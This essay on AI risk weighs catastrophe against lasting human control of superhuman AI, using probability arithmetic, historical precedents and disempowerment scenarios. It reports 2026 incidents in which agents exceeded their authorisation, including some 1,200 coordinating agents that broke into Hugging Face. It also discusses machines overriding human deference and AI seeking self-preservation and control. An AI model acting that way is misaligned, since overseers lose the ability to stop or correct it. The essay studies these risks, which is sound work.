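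If we discount extinction because it lacks precedent, we should also discount lasting control over superhuman machines, and which discount should be larger depends on the precedents for each. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that people who hear a story of how AI destroys humanity tend to point out how speculative it is. They ask that survival stories face the same test, and think these may turn out to be just as speculative. That is fair, but finding that survival stories are speculative would not make stories of destruction any less so.

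Assuming that transformative AI arrives removes some of the doubt that comes from an argument having many steps. Suppose a case for catastrophe has six steps, the first two about arrival, and each step is 80 percent likely if the earlier ones hold. The probability that all six hold is about 26 percent. If we assume arrival, the probability that the remaining four hold is about 41 percent. Neither figure is the probability of catastrophe, which could also happen for reasons outside the argument.

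Distrust of the people making a prediction is a reason to give their opinion less weight, but it is not evidence for the opposite opinion. Assuming that transformative AI arrives should also reduce the distrust a little, because people who predicted both its arrival and catastrophe would have been right about the first. It is also harder than it used to be to dismiss everyone who worries as eccentric. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, warns that humanity could lose control over superhuman AI.

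### When the discount is on speed

A sceptic can legitimately favour the safe future by discounting fast arrival. Suppose they give fast arrival a 10 percent chance, slow arrival 30 percent and no transformative AI 60 percent. They think catastrophe would follow a fast arrival 60 percent of the time and a slow one 20 percent of the time. Fast and slow arrival then each contribute 6 percentage points of catastrophe, for a total of 12. Since the chance of arrival is 40 percent, the risk of catastrophe given arrival is 30 percent.

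Applying a tenfold penalty to fast arrival, because sudden leaps in technology are rare, cuts its probability from 10 percent to 1 percent and its contribution to the probability of catastrophe to 0.6 percentage points. If the other nine points go to no transformative AI, the probability of catastrophe is 6.6 percent and the probability of transformative AI is 31 percent, so the risk of catastrophe given arrival is about 21 percent. If they go to slow arrival instead, the probabilities are 8.4 percent and 40 percent, and the risk given arrival is also 21 percent.

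Even a penalty that ruled out fast arrival would leave the risk given arrival at 20 percent, which is the risk when arrival is slow. A twofold penalty would lower it only to about 26 percent. If fast and slow arrival were equally dangerous, no penalty on speed would change the risk given arrival.

#### How strong a penalty does fast arrival deserve?

The answer depends on what "fast" means. Nick Bostrom defined the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2014 as fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades to centuries. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats these definitions. A tenfold penalty is easy to accept for a transition of minutes to days but much harder to defend for one of months to years.

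Chan and colleagues consider whether recursive self-improvement could compress years of progress into months or less. They weigh the growing workforce of AI researchers against the fact that new ideas get harder to find. The balance depends on r, the returns to research effort. Once AI has fully automated the research, progress slows if r is below 1, continues at a steady pace if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1.

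The cited central estimates of r for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

The condition that nothing else gets in the way is demanding. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates rest on limited data. Training runs can take three months or more, which could slow progress. A shortage of computing power could also slow it if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, but nobody knows whether they do. A sceptic can reasonably doubt a rapid acceleration, but its strangeness alone wouldn't justify a tenfold penalty.

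A sceptic also has to say whether they doubt that AI's capabilities will grow quickly or that the economy will change quickly. AI could become far more capable inside a laboratory within months while the economy hardly changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that some researchers find this scenario especially worrying, because outsiders would see little until the company decided to release its systems. The slow spread of electricity, Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent, is good evidence against sudden economic change but weaker evidence against a sudden gain in capability.

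#### Is fast arrival really more dangerous?

Chan and colleagues think a very rapid acceleration would increase the risks, mainly because people would have less time to prepare. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to make a vaccine and give it to each person. Researchers who hand over their work to AI could also lose the chance, and eventually the skill, to notice when something has gone wrong. A country or company with a modest lead could turn it into a decisive one before anyone else could respond.

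As an example of weak oversight, they describe roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on tests of their hacking ability. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But this happened at today's pace of progress, so it is also a reason to worry about transformative AI arriving slowly.

On the other side, they mention that AI could speed up safety research as much as capabilities research. It might become superhuman in a few areas, such as mathematics, long before it was superhuman in general, which would give people a warning. Even superhuman systems might have to wait for physical experiments, supply chains and regulators.

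In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) mathematically models a danger of slow arrival. In the model, each advance to a stronger system carries some danger, however long the advance takes, and more danger builds up every month that people operate a dangerous system. Slowing down doesn't change the danger of each advance, but it increases the total danger by adding months of operation.

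Gan fits the model to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers it as an example rather than a measurement. The model uses hazards, which add up over time. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so 75 percent corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39.

To isolate the effect of slower development, suppose that half of this hazard comes from the advances and half from the months of operation, a split invented for illustration. If development takes twice as long and nobody uses the extra time to make AI safer, the hazard from operation doubles. This raises the total hazard to about 2.08 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 87.5 percent. If safety research during the extra time halved both hazards throughout, the probability would instead fall to about 65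 percent.

So the benefit of slow arrival comes from what people do with the time. In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original path of development while still putting its spare computing power into safety. If safety research is productive enough, the risk falls from 75 percent to 8 percent. Gan points out that nobody has measured how productive it is. A sceptic who moves probability from fast to slow arrival therefore needs a reason to expect people to use the time well. *Why They Disagree* includes one such argument, that developers will build advanced AI gradually, learn more at each stage and add safeguards as they go.

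Discounting rapid change is also different from discounting early arrival, since transformative AI could arrive in 2070 and then change everything within a year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of a catastrophe over time, and compares that total for early and late superintelligence. Someone who thinks arrival by 2035 is far-fetched, but still expects it eventually, should expect the risk to come later. They should lower their estimate of the total only if they think the extra decades would make the world better prepared.

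### Which decisions depend on which number

The overall risk of catastrophe can be much lower than the risk if transformative AI arrives, as in the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*. Ord started from roughly a one in two chance that AI agents will outperform people at almost every task within the coming century. *Critical review of The Precipice* reports that he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the century at one in six, with about ten percentage points of it due to unaligned AI. If a catastrophe from unaligned AI requires AI that capable, his figures imply a risk of about 20 percent if it arrives, twice the 10 percent people usually quote.

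Cappelen and colleagues use similar arithmetic to work out what an optimist must believe. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity, either because the science is too hard or because people ban the research. To keep the overall risk below 5 percent, the optimist must think that humanity has at least a 75 percent chance of surviving AI that does become that powerful. Cappelen and colleagues are considering a period of a few thousand years, so even the 80 percent chance that AI never becomes that powerful is a bold claim.

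If transformative AI is unlikely to arrive, the reason also matters. If the science is too hard, nobody has to do anything to prevent a catastrophe. If the reason is a ban, somebody has to bring it about and enforce it, and a person who relaxes because the overall risk is low may be relying on work that others have not done.

The overall risk is the right number for comparing AI with other dangers, so a discount on the chance of arrival should affect how a funder chooses between them. Suppose a research programme would lower the risk given arrival from 50 percent to 45, and its funder has to pay for it now. With a 40 percent chance of arrival, the programme removes two percentage points of overall risk. With a 4 percent chance, it removes only 0.2 points, and the money might do more good if spent on preventing pandemics.

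The discount should not affect a decision about whether to launch a superintelligent system that is ready. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) begins with a simple version of this choice, in which the only goal is to lengthen the lives of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if a launch succeeds and medicine can keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x must be below about 97 percent. If success would give people only 60 years, the limit is about 33 percent.

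These limits depend heavily on the assumptions, and would be very different if future generations counted. But every version of the calculation uses the risk we would face if superintelligence were launched. A developer who puts the overall risk at only 2 percent because they think superintelligence will probably never exist should not use that figure when deciding whether to switch it on.

People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on a rule that takes effect only if the danger arises. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use AI for AI research only if they finished training it at least, say, nine months earlier. This rule would slow development most if AI research were accelerating rapidly. The group therefore thinks that people who doubt a rapid acceleration may accept the rule, since they would expect it to impose little burden.

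The two numbers also change differently with new evidence. Of the two people who put the overall risk at 2 percent, one does so because they doubt transformative AI will arrive, and the other because they expect it to go well. If both come to think arrival has a 50 percent chance, without changing their minds about what would follow, the first should raise their estimate of the overall risk to 25 percent and the second to 2.5 percent. If arrival becomes certain, their estimates should be 50 percent and 5 percent.

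## What precedents exist for controlling, or losing out to, something more capable?

If neither future has an exact precedent, the weirdness discount should be smaller for the one with closer precedents. Nobody has dealt with a superhuman machine, so every precedent is an analogy. People who expect a catastrophe point to animals and societies that lost out to more powerful newcomers, while people who expect a safe future point to cases in which someone controlled a more capable party or lived peacefully beside it.

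Three questions help to judge how closely a case resembles superhuman AI:

- Was the stronger party more intelligent in general, or did it only have better weapons, more money or more expertise?
- Did the weaker party shape what the stronger one wanted, as developers try to do when they train AI?
- Did the stronger party still need the weaker one, for instance for its labour?

### Cases of displacement

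The "gorilla problem" is computer scientist Stuart Russell's name for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once machines are much more intelligent than them. The human and gorilla lineages split around ten million years ago and still share almost 98 percent of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world (Campanella, 2024). Gorillas survive, but their future now depends on what people decide about forests and poaching.

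The gorilla case resembles superhuman AI in that humans have greater general intelligence than gorillas and little need of them. The main difference is that the gorillas' ancestors had no say in what humans would want, whereas developers design and train AI systems. Russell himself proposes using this advantage to build machines that are uncertain about their true objective, which he thinks would make them more deferential.

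Suppose a machine's goal is to benefit people, and it estimates that its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to them and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 2. If it defers to someone who knows whether the plan is good, that person will stop it if it is bad. This raises the expected value to 6, which gives the machine a reason to let people stop it.

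The machine's reason to defer weakens as it becomes more certain that its plan is good. Suppose it is 95 percent sure, and the person makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time. Going ahead is now worth 9, while deferring is worth only 8.5. Ignoring the person might still be good for people, but they would not be in control. Gorillas never had even this much protection from humans, but the protection is least dependable when the machine's judgement is much better than ours.

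Many large mammals fared worse than gorillas. Mammoths and giant ground sloths disappeared from the Americas after people arrived, although researchers dispute how much a changing climate contributed. People more clearly caused the extinction of Steller's sea cow, which Europeans first described in 1741 and hunters had wiped out by about 1768. The hunters' need for meat did not protect the sea cow, because no crew gained anything by leaving animals for the next one. Farmers have a reason to keep their own herds going, and more than a billion cattle are alive today. People's need for cattle has kept the animals numerous but has not given them any control over their lives.

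Colonial conquerors were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, so their victories are poor evidence about what a more intelligent newcomer would do. But they do show that a society can lose its independence to a small group if the newcomers have better weapons and its own people are divided. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with a few hundred Spaniards, who exploited a civil war and the spread of disease. Hernán Cortés relied on allies who resented Aztec rule.

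What conquerors needed affected how they treated the people they conquered. British settlers in Australia mostly wanted land, and they devastated the Aboriginal population. In the Andes, the Spanish needed miners and forced local people to work for them. The East India Company needed taxpayers and soldiers, and most of its soldiers were Indian. Being needed made a people more likely to survive, though it often led to forced labour. Colonised peoples could also learn their rulers' languages, laws and technologies, and many later regained independence. People who lost out to superhuman AI could not expect to catch up in the same way.

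### Cases of control and coexistence

Shareholders control managers who understand the business far better than they do. They choose the managers, decide how to pay them, and can dismiss or sue them. Managers also need the shareholders' capital. Frauds still happen, but the arrangement usually works well enough for people to entrust their savings to strangers. One reason is that shareholders can hire auditors as intelligent as the managers. If the manager were a superhuman AI system, an equally intelligent auditor would have to be another AI system, and the shareholders would then have to trust the auditor.

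A corporation can be more capable than any one person, and the law treats it as an agent with rights. Salib and Goldstein (2026) want to give AI systems some of the same rights, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property, to protect humans. They argue that under present law, people and AI systems would probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by destroying or permanently disempowering the other, no matter what the other side does.

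Suppose people and AI systems each get 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4, and the opponent gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If rights made trade possible, and trade added 2 to each side's gain from mutual peace, mutual peace would give each side 5, while a surprise attack would still give the attacker 4. Neither would then want to attack unless it expected the other to. This result depends on the gains from trade, which require people to have something that AI systems want to buy. Corporations are a weak precedent here because they always need people to run them.

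Civilian governments command armies that could easily overthrow them. Soldiers are better armed than civilians but no more intelligent. The government chooses and trains them, and they depend on it for pay. Civilian control has lasted for generations in many countries, while others have had repeated coups.

The Ottoman sultans went unusually far to shape their soldiers' motives. They took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and raised them in barracks as the sultan's slaves. These soldiers, the Janissaries, were a disciplined force for generations, but the method failed as they gradually acquired wealth and connections in Istanbul. They later killed Sultan Osman II and blocked military reforms. Sultan Mahmud II restored control by destroying the corps in 1826, which he could do only because he had other troops who could fight the Janissaries.

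Geoffrey Hinton thinks the right model for AI is a mother and her baby, which he called "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. At a conference in Las Vegas, he predicted that intelligent AI systems will soon want to stay alive and gain more control, so he advised developers against trying to dominate them. He wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts instead (Fortune, 2025).

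In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, Hinton accepts that an AI system could rewrite its own code to stop caring, but says it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because it would be bad for the baby. He also suggests that only other advanced AI systems could restrain one that went rogue.

Mothers show that a more intelligent being can care reliably about a less intelligent one. But a baby can only influence its mother, not correct or stop her, and she will have it vaccinated even if it screams. Successfully copying this relationship would therefore produce a future that is safe and good for people but ruled by AI. A mother's concern also evolved over a very long time, because babies with uncaring mothers tended to die, and the baby had no part in creating it. Developers would have to produce a similar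 concern in AI through training, and a system can learn to behave well in training without caring about anyone.

The economist Robin Hanson puts less weight on motives. In *Prefer law to values*, he says most of his students wanted future robots to be weak, short-lived and easy to kill. He thinks this is a mistake, and that people should want skilled, law-abiding robots to trade with while robots are only moderately capable. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will be like retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need their neighbours to respect their property. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their investments if robots used the same law among themselves as with people.

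In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that people have spent recent millennia developing trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with others who look, talk and act differently. This record is impressive, but all the parties in it were human, as are retirees and younger workers. Younger workers are generally no more intelligent than retirees, many are retirees' children, and in democracies retirees can vote. Nearly all younger workers also expect to grow old, whereas an AI system that does not age would have no retirement of its own to protect.

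*Might law save us from uncaring AI* examines when a powerful AI system would gain by robbing people. Leaving aside any effect on the law, theft pays if the value of the property, minus the cost of stealing it, is greater than the value of what its owner might produce with it. Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to an AI system, stealing it costs 10, and the owner would use it to produce goods worth 5. The theft pays, because 90 is more than 5. But if AI systems relied on the same property law to deal with one another, a theft that weakened the law might cost them 200, and it would no longer pay. The essay describes a shift from expecting law to protect people only while AI was about as weak as they are to taking Hanson's view somewhat more seriously.

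Colonial history is a reason to doubt that the law would keep applying equally to everyone. British settlers in Australia respected one another's property while they took Aboriginal land. They could deny Aboriginal people the law's protection without weakening it much among themselves.

Even if Hanson is right, he describes coexistence, not control. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the term "peaceful human disempowerment" for a future in which people's share of wealth, prestige and decisions declines without major violence. Such a future could be safe or catastrophic, depending on how much influence people kept.

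### Comparing the cases

| Stronger and weaker party | Was the stronger more intelligent in general? | Did the weaker shape its motives? | Did the stronger still need the weaker? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and other apes | Yes | No | No | Other apes survive where people let them |
| Humans and large mammals | Yes | No | Sometimes, for food | Many species died out, while cattle multiplied under human control |
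| Colonisers and colonised | No | Very little | Often, for labour or taxes | Conquest and many deaths, often followed by independence |
| Managers and owners | No, only more expert | Yes | Yes, for capital | Owners usually keep control |
| Armies and civilians | No, only better armed | Yes | Yes, for pay and supplies | Lasting control in some countries, coups in others |
| Mothers and babies | Yes, until the child grows up | Very little, since the motives evolved | Not for her own survival | Usually good care, without control |
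| Workers and retirees | No | Partly, as parents and voters | Not for labour | Retirees usually keep their wealth |
| Superhuman AI and people | Yes | Developers try to | At first, but perhaps not later | Unknown |

None of these cases combines the features that superhuman AI would have. Nobody in the table keeps lasting control of something with greater general intelligence, and the apes and large mammals that lost out had not designed their competitor. Readers who think intelligence matters most will find the apes the closest precedent, while those who think design matters most will prefer the managers and the soldiers.

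The rows with a large gap in intelligence and little or no need for the weaker party are the most relevant to the later stages of AI development. They include apes, which have fared badly, and babies, who do well because their mothers care about them. With so few cases this is weak evidence, but it suggests that once AI systems no longer need people, a good outcome would depend heavily on those systems' goals. The table doesn't justify drastically lowering the probability of either catastrophe or safety, and turning it into a number is a further problem.

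### Gradual disempowerment

Technological change has usually made people better off in the end, and this is probably the most popular precedent for a safe future. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests because they needed people to take part. AI may remove that need, and the precedent would then no longer hold. For example, a government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, but it loses that reason if machines can do the same work better and more cheaply.

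This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Companies replace workers with machines to cut costs, officials rely on AI to draft laws and decide cases, and AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch. Anyone who refuses to use AI in these ways loses ground to competitors who do. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder for people to resist in another. For example, they might ask the state to protect their incomes, but a state that no longer depends on their work has less reason to do so.

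States that live on oil revenue are a partial test of what happens to people when their labour matters less. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such states lose their incentive to look after their citizens, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The poverty claim is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend much of their oil income on public jobs and services. But citizens of those two countries cannot vote their rulers out. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its workers heavily. These cases suggest that people can still live comfortably when their labour matters less, and that their political power depends partly on the institutions they had beforehand.

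*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also predicts that people will be comfortable but powerless. States and companies would lose their incentive to care about people, but governments could use the wealth from AI to pay everyone an income. The danger is that whoever holds power when AI replaces labour will keep it, and society will become permanently static.

The best reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which agrees that people could lose their wages but denies that machines would end up with the money. Some people would still own capital, and their AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, people could tax them. People with money would also decide which films and books sold, even if AI systems made all of them. A few dozen people would control the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI advisers were honest, these people would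 learn that they were about to lose power and would have strong reason to prevent it.

The reply concludes that unless AI systems are misaligned, power would probably pass to a small number of people rather than to machines. Its author guesses that everyone losing power despite a technical solution to alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

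This seems right about the owners and leaders, at least for a while, but if a handful of people permanently controlled the future, the rest of humanity would still have lost its influence over it. The argument also relies on legal owners and officeholders keeping real power. British tax collectors still work in the king's name, although he no longer decides how to spend the revenue. On the other hand, British kings lost their power through open conflict rather than a drift that nobody noticed. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and a later revolt drove out James II.

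Those struggles support another objection, from Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the danger worse but omit feedback that would slow it down. People who are losing their jobs or votes can organise, and they may do so long before AI can replace everyone. This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely. It does not make a safe future correspondingly more likely, because Jedlička also expects that fear of what AI will do could itself cause serious social conflict.

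### Thirteen kinds of precedent for catastrophe

An essay published in January 2026 lists thirteen ways in which superintelligence could go wrong and gives historical precedents for each. Besides conquests and mutinies, they include:

- **Pursuing the wrong target.** Soviet factories had to produce a set weight of nails, so they made a few huge ones that nobody could use.
- **Moving too fast for people to intervene.** In 2012 a faulty trading program at the firm Knight Capital lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes while its engineers looked for the cause.
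- **Becoming too useful to switch off.** The protocol that directs traffic between networks on the internet has no built-in security, but replacing it would disrupt the whole internet.
- **Drifting from the original purpose.** Puritans founded Harvard to train ministers, and over the centuries it became a secular university.

These examples are evidence against the claim that nothing resembling the feared behaviour has ever happened. In the Knight Capital case, a machine did serious damage while the people responsible for it were watching, so this component of a catastrophe has a real precedent.

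A precedent for one part of an outcome is much weaker evidence about the whole outcome. Humanity survived every event on the list, and so did most of the institutions involved. Knight Capital's losses nearly bankrupted it, but the stock market kept operating. A catastrophic future would require the damage to spread further than it did in any of these cases, and these cases don't establish that it would.

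The list also includes failures but not the corresponding successes. To estimate how often hired soldiers turn on their employers, one would also have to count the many who took their pay and went home. Someone could compile an equally long list for the safe future, with soldiers who obeyed, machines that operators stopped in time, and laws that made dangerous products safer. None of those successes would show that people can control a superhuman system permanently. The lists make both futures less strange, but they can't be used to estimate how likely either one is.

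### No technology has ended humanity

People who expect a safe future can also say that humanity has survived every technology so far. Those who worry about AI often reply that we couldn't have observed anything else, because a technology that killed everyone would have left nobody to observe it. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

People disagree about how much humanity's survival so far should reassure the survivors. Suppose there have been 20 potentially dangerous technologies. If each had a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving them all was 98 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it was 12 percent. An outside observer who initially thought these rates equally likely would now favour the lower one by about eight to one. But survivors were certain to find that humanity had survived, whichever rate was correct. If they should allow fully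 for this, their survival is no evidence about which rate it was.

It may be a mistake to discount our survival entirely because we could not have observed our own extinction. If all fifty marksmen in a firing squad missed a prisoner, she would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though she could not have observed her own death. Similarly, our survival may be some evidence that past technologies were not very dangerous.

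The selection effect also applies only to extinction. People who had lost control of their future to a machine would still be around to notice, so the absence of such cases is real evidence. But it comes from machines very different from transformative AI. Bicycles and telescopes couldn't kill everyone or take control, and even nuclear weapons, which might come close to killing everyone, have no plans of their own. The record therefore gives good reason to expect that people will survive the next ordinary tool, but it is much weaker evidence about machines that plan better than people do.

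### The incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised. Unlike most other precedents, these incidents involve AI itself rather than an analogy to it.

The incidents support worries about catastrophe because control lapsed at companies that were trying to keep it. Training had not made the agents reliably respect their limits, and some agents helped one another exceed them. The incidents also support hopes of lasting control because, unlike a permanent loss of control, they could be discovered and corrected. People found out what had happened, stopped the agents, and paused some work while they improved their safeguards.

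People were able to restore control under conditions that may not last. Investigators could understand what the agents had done, and the agents ran on computers that people could turn off. A superhuman system might hide its actions better or have copies elsewhere. If lapses become rarer and shorter as AI systems become more capable, that will be evidence that people are learning to control them. If people discover lapses later and find them harder to reverse, that will be evidence against it. Both kinds of evidence would leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

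### Two regularities that fit the same history

Throughout recorded history, humans have been both in charge and the most capable species. Someone who expects humans to keep control can cite the pattern that humans have always been in charge, and someone who expects them to lose it can cite the pattern that the most capable species has been in charge. Both patterns fit the record equally well, and they will imply different outcomes for the first time when machines surpass people.

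In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a general version of this difficulty, which he called the new riddle of induction. He invented the word "grue". With 2100 as the cut-off, an object is grue if it is green and examined before 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the same observations seem to support both the prediction that emeralds first examined after 2100 will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

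Goodman answered that people should prefer "green" because they have long used it to make successful predictions, while nobody has used "grue" that way. This settles the choice for emeralds but helps less with AI, because "human" and "capable" are both ordinary words with a long history of use, and neither regularity contains an artificial date. More years of human control over weaker machines would not help us choose between the two regularities, because both predict it.

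Knowing what causes an outcome can help predict it when counting past cases can't. Suppose every champion of a village chess club has been both a member of the Novak family and the best player in the village. Then a stronger player called Weber moves in. The club's records fit "a Novak always wins" and "the best player always wins" equally well, but anyone who understands chess will bet on Weber, because winning depends on skill rather than surname.

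With AI, the causes of control are less certain. Humans dominate other species largely because they can plan, cooperate and pass on what they learn. Machines that did these things better than people would have the same advantages, which is a reason to expect the more capable side to end up in control again. But people build the machines, supply their electricity and train their motives, whereas apes did nothing similar for humans. This could keep people in charge even of something more capable.

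The pattern of more capable parties controlling less capable ones also fails within human societies, where the most intelligent people rarely rule. That may be because capability matters less than it seems, or because the differences between people are too small to outweigh numbers and institutions. Researchers can test some of the possible causes before superhuman AI exists. They can give people a system that outperforms them at one task, hide a flaw in its work, and measure whether they find it. The motives instilled in the Janissaries did not last, and researchers can also check whether those that developers train into an AI system survive when it becomes more capable or its circumstances change.

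## What should one believe if the argument for catastrophe is unreliable?

Historical precedents do not settle who would control superhuman AI, so the case for catastrophe depends heavily on theoretical arguments about how such systems would behave. Many people distrust those arguments, which is a reason not to accept their conclusion, but it doesn't justify expecting safety.

Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of confusing the two. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, that existential risk from AI is a "distant possibility" like every other future, and that we should therefore go ahead with AI. In Alexander's summary, Cowen is arguing that we have no idea what will happen, so it will be fine.

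Cowen also argues, more convincingly, that it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a society holds together, so people who argue about AI for long enough will tend to become pessimistic. If he is right, the arguments for catastrophe are less reliable than they seem to the people who make them. But we would still need to know how large the risk is if those arguments are wrong.

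### The collider formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this problem:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

X is the catastrophe, and A is the claim that the argument about it is sound. P(X given A) is the risk that the argument implies. P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound, and P(not-A) is the chance that it contains a serious mistake. P(X given not-A) is the risk of catastrophe if the argument contains such a mistake. We call this the fallback probability because we return to it when the argument turns out to be worthless.

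Their first example is a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A careful reader might think there is one chance in a thousand that the report is badly wrong, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The reader should then put the risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, with nearly all of it coming from the possibility that the report is wrong.

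They had particle colliders in mind. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared it could create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Physicists calculated a risk below two in a billion per year, but their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent, far larger than the calculated risk.

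After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that its safety case relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the observation selection effect. They corrected the mistake and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so on their analysis the unsound argument had a true conclusion.

Ord and colleagues were less reassured about the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would make a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that someone had made a mistake was much greater. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the risk of catastrophe if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues said nobody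 had shown that it was.

This may be too demanding, since most experiments are harmless even when nobody has proved it. They make a similar point themselves about dropping a pencil. We can't rule out that dropping it would destroy the world, but we know of no way it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. So even for colliders, the answer depends on the fallback.

### The same formula with AI

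Doubt raised the risk estimates for colliders because the physicists' figures were so low that almost any other figure would have been higher. Ord and colleagues note that doubt has the opposite effect on an argument that implies a very high risk. It lowers the estimate towards the fallback, but not below it.

Suppose transformative AI arrives, and one person thinks an argument for catastrophe has a 30 percent chance of being sound. If it is sound, the risk of catastrophe is 90 percent. Another person thinks an argument for safety has the same 30 percent chance of being sound, and that argument implies a risk of 2 percent.

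| Fallback risk | Risk after the doubtful argument for catastrophe | Risk after the doubtful argument for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.7% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 41% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 62% | 35.6% |

The fallback has a 70 percent weight in every row, so it matters more than either argument. Doubting the argument more increases that weight. If the first person lowers the chance that the argument is sound from 30 percent to 10 percent, their estimate of the risk falls to about 10 percent with a fallback of 1 percent, but only to 54 percent with a fallback of 50 percent.

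With a fallback of 1 percent, the first person must be more than 95 percent sure the argument is unsound to get the risk below 5 percent. If the fallback is above 5 percent, doubting the argument can't get the risk that low, and they would need a positive reason to expect safety.

A serious argument can still have a low chance of being sound. Ord and colleagues divide soundness into the theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. If an argument about AI has a 60 percent chance of using an adequate theory, a 55 percent chance of applying it adequately if the theory is adequate, and a 90 percent chance of containing no calculation errors, its chance of being sound is about 30 percent. Even some defenders of the case for catastrophe make modest claims for it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls one version credible given current research, but not yet established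 as sound.

Why an argument fails also affects what one should believe instead. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the usual argument and describes what the world might look like if each gap matters. In one case, AI systems trade shares, make films and try to make Walmart profitable, but none pursues its goal so consistently that it tries to control everything. In another, the values of AI systems differ from ours no more than people's values differ from one another's. It would be good news about AI if the argument failed for either reason, but we would learn very little if it failed only because nobody had properly supported one of its steps.

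A fallback of 20 percent could be an average of such cases. For example, half of the ways the argument could fail might leave a risk of 5 percent, and the other half a risk of 35 percent. The risk can be as high as 35 percent because other dangers, such as a cult asking an obedient system for a virus, remain even if the argument about power-seeking AI fails.

### Equal shares

The simplest fallback is to give every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour one. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. If the possibilities are catastrophe and safety, each gets 50 percent. Alexander recommends the same figure for a statement we know nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic".

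The problem with giving each possibility equal probability is that the result depends on how we divide the possibilities. If we list extinction, disempowerment, human control, good rule by AI and a merger with machines, catastrophe accounts for two of the five, or 40 percent. If we then split human control into control by companies, by governments and by an international body, catastrophe accounts for two of seven, or 29 percent. Listing many kinds of extinction instead could raise its share above 90 percent.

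Alexander illustrates this with an alien starship a hundred miles long. The aliens might want to study us, convert us, buy uranium or settle on Venus, and with enough imagination we could list 99 such possibilities alongside the one in which they kill us. That wouldn't reduce the danger to 1 percent, because some possibilities would be far more specific than others and we'd have no reason to consider them equally likely.

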